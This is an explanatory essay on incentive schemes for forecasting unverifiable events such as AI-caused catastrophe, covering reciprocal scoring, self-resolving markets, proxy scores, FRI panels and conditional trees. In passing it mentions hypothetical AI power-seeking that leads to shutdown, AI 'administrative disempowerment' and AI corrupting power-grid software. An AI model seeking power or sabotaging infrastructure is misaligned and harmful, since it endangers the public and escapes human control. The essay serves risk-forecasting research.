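In reciprocal scoring, a forecaster earns a prize for predicting what other forecasters will say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes recruiting people with strong track records, dividing them into separate groups, and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows.

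In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and each wins a prize if all three give the same number. A lazy guess is 0, a quick web search gives 100 million, and serious modelling gives 500 million. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The serious answer becomes the only stable one if Anna always does the work, Bob and Charlie know that someone does, and everybody expects serious work to lead to the same number.

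Requiring forecasters to expect a single answer is demanding. Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model in which honesty is best, but it assumes that forecasters start with no view in common. Suppose instead that everyone starts from a well-known estimate of 10. One forecaster's own research gives 20, and she weights the two numbers equally, so her honest answer is 15. She expects other people's research to average 15 as well. If they are honest, each will go halfway from 10 to their own result, for an average of 12.5, so she should report 12.5 to win the prize. If everyone shades their answers this way, she should go down to 11.25, and the same reasoning continues until they all report 10. They stop short of 10 if they also care about accuracy. If all of them value it as much as the prize, she reports 13.3.

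An experiment on short-term questions was more encouraging. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of the month. One group competed for prizes under ordinary scoring. Another competed under reciprocal scoring, measured against the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments). A third knew that accuracy would not count. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for ordinary scoring, −0.52 for reciprocal scoring and −0.34 for the third group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of forecasts, ordinary scoring did better than reciprocal scoring, with −0.61 against −0.51. Reciprocal scoring therefore got people to make an effort with little loss of accuracy, but on questions where anyone could look up recent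 figures, which is not possible for extinction.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) used reciprocal scoring for the long-run questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related subjects. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they went through four stages of forecasting and debate, and could earn rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

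The table shows the median answers on AI from about 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts. A catastrophe is defined as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
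| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

Superforecasters and experts were closer on the probability of catastrophe from all causes by 2100, which they put at 9% and 20% respectively, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger (2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" after months of debate and millions of words in *Forecasting existential risks*, and calls it puzzling that people with an incentive to persuade each other did not end up closer.

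Reciprocal scoring encourages honest forecasts only if people expect careful work to lead to one answer, and here careful people clearly reached different ones. The prize may also have been too weak to have an effect, because it depended on squared distance, which barely penalizes the differences that matter most for rare disasters. A superforecaster who says 0.03% when the target is 1.1% loses about 0.0001 points, while someone who is 20 percentage points off on an ordinary question loses 0.04, about 350 times as much.

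The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of the tournament's short-run questions that now have answers. Three of them were about how well language models would do on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the models did better than either group had expected.

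| Test | Experts' probability for the actual result | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the three results were independent, they would favour the experts by 17 to 1, but the same few years of progress in language models drove all of them, so odds of 2 or 3 to 1 are more realistic. The odds also concern only the speed of progress, and a person can be right about speed and wrong about danger. Forecasters have continued to underestimate progress, though. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes blow-up in September.

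### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the other group with people who come later:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts, and each report a probability once.
2. After every report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
3. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else earns money for moving the forecast towards the final one, and loses money for moving it away.

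If the previous forecast was q′, a forecaster reports q, and the final forecast is r, the payment is

r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)).

Someone who raises the forecast from 10% to 20% earns 0.085 if the market ends at 25%, and loses 0.037 if it ends back at 10%.

An honest forecaster cannot predict which way later evidence will move the forecast, so her best guess of the final forecast is her own probability. But later forecasters see her report, so she can influence the final forecast, and the payment formula gives her a reason to push them towards certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if at least k people with fresh evidence forecast after her, because their evidence outweighs hers. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational and risk-neutral and share a starting view. It also assumes that each person's evidence is independent of everyone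 else's given the truth, and is neither worthless nor overwhelming. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, everyone outside the last k earns zero, which makes herding less attractive than honesty.

For a question about extinction, independent evidence is the hardest of these conditions to meet, because most people are weighing the same few arguments. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested the design on people, and call such tests the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a 2024 review, doubts that ordinary trading would work if the market paid traders according to its own closing price, calling that "a bubble without a fundamental value". One market on whether scientific findings would replicate settled on its final prices and predicted 75% of the results correctly, but its traders had believed real outcomes would decide their payments.

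### Scoring against an estimate

A proxy scoring rule puts an estimate of the probability where the outcome would normally go. In the quadratic version that Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, analyse, a report y earns 1 − (y − z)², where z is the estimate, or proxy. If the forecaster expects the proxy to average m with variance v, her expected score is

1 − (y − m)² − v,

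which is highest at y = m. Honesty is therefore best exactly when the proxy is *unbiased*, meaning that its average equals the true probability. It can be wrong on any one question.

For the proxy, Witkowski and colleagues move the mean forecast M away from 50%, to M²/(M² + (1 − M)²), because averages tend to be too close to 50%. Suppose a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Two people each privately see a different flip land heads. Each should forecast a 68% chance of heads on the next flip, but their combined evidence supports 76%.

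A test of this proxy score used 98 geopolitical questions from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. With 30 questions, the proxy score picked the better of two forecasters an estimated 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores that used the real outcomes. That is good enough for spotting talent early, the use that *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* suggests.

The same formula would be dangerous for extinction. It turns a mean of 3% into 0.1%, so a forecaster who believes 3% and knows the formula does best by reporting 0.1%. Researchers chose how far the formula moves the mean by looking at earlier questions with known answers, and no such questions exist for extinction.

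### A panel that judges its own forecasts

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since 2025. It describes three detailed scenarios for AI progress by 2030, called "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Nobody could say objectively in 2030 which scenario had come true, so FRI asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each one as the best match in 2030. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%.

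*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) first presented the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a critic who writes as titotal, showed why the two differ. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should answer 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. FRI corrected the wording but defended the question, because it can be scored and because a whole panel is more trustworthy than one stubborn member. But the answer still mixes a view about AI with a view about the panel, and many respondents probably missed the distinction.

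The critic who first spotted the mistake also complained that even the slow scenario has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers. The question asks for the best match, so the list covers every forecast, but anyone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes must still choose "slow".

FRI also uses the scenarios as conditions. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave these probabilities that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity:

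| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

At most one column will apply, and most of what it covers is decades away, so these numbers are opinions that nobody can score soon. The next wave, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits, and its forecasts for rapid progress included a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

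The panel will also decide whether artificial general intelligence exists. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists, and a median date of 2050 if they do.

### Replacing a distant event with nearer ones

Conditional trees keep the ordinary scoring rules but change the question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to name nearer events that would change their minds about a distant one. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) reports that 21 AI experts took part and that the "ultimate question" was whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. The candidate events included an AI-caused "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 and somebody shutting down an AI system before 2050 because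 it sought power. Some of the candidate events appear in the Manifold question *Conditional on the following events*.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a warning event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She puts the probability of extinction at 10% if it happens and 1% if it doesn't, so her overall probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. In 2030 she moves to 10% or 1%, depending on whether the event happened. An event that would move her only to 3% or 2.75% is hardly worth asking about. Ordinary scoring works for the 20%, but the 10% and the 1% still can't be checked.

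Leaving a route to extinction out of the tree causes the largest relative error when the warning event doesn't happen. Suppose an unlisted route adds 2 percentage points whether or not the event happens, so the right figures are 12% with it and 3% without it, and the right total is 4.8%. Before 2030, the forecaster's 2.8% is too low by a factor of 1.7. If the event doesn't happen, she drops to 1% when she should be at 3%, which is too low by a factor of three, because she treats the absence of one danger as reassurance about all of them. She can limit the error by giving "extinction without any of these warnings" its own estimate, as she would for a catch-all.

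A single tree of questions may also not suit everyone. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, FRI found that the questions most informative to people worried about AI were mostly about alignment, while sceptics would learn more from questions about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm.

### The forecaster who sees what others missed

Scores based on agreement can discourage forecasters from reporting what only they have noticed. Suppose the other group's median for an AI catastrophe is 1%, and one forecaster raises her own estimate to 6% after thinking of a route nobody else has considered. Under reciprocal scoring, she does best by reporting 1% and keeping the idea to herself. A proxy built from the group's forecasts creates the same incentive. Ordinary scoring would reward her for reporting 6% if the catastrophe happened and someone survived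 to pay her.

Karger and colleagues answer that large teams make private knowledge rare. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. This argument holds for their example, an untranslated article. But if each person has only a 1% chance of having an idea, the whole team misses it 61% of the time. Even when one member thinks of it, the team's median moves only if she convinces about half the team.

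Self-resolving markets work better for her because later participants see her forecast. If she moves the market from 1% to 6%, she earns 0.059 if it ends at 6% and loses 0.033 if it returns to 1%. The bet is worth making if she thinks she has more than a 36% chance of convincing the others. But they have little reason to follow a number without an explanation. Letting her publish her reasons would help, although the persuasion tournament let people share their reasons on a large scale and few changed their forecasts.

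A second reply is that the realistic alternative is no incentive at all, and in the 2021 experiment the people who knew that accuracy would not count did worst. The method's advocates also claim less for it than its critics suppose. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose it as a supplement to ordinary scoring and acknowledge that the gains in knowledge may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

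I think the objection succeeds against using an agreement score alone, but that a tournament can meet most of it by collecting three answers. The first two, which titotal suggested, are the forecaster's own probability, which is not scored, and her prediction of the group's answer, which is. She can then answer 6% and 1% without hurting her score, and the gap gives readers a reason to ask what she has seen. The third is an early sign that her route to catastrophe would produce within a few years, with a probability that can be scored in the ordinary way. If she thinks AI could cause a catastrophe by corrupting the software that runs power grids, she can forecast smaller failures of that kind by 2030. A prize for adding the question would give her a reason to disclose the route. Some routes would give no early sign, and for those she can offer only her unscored 6% and her argument.
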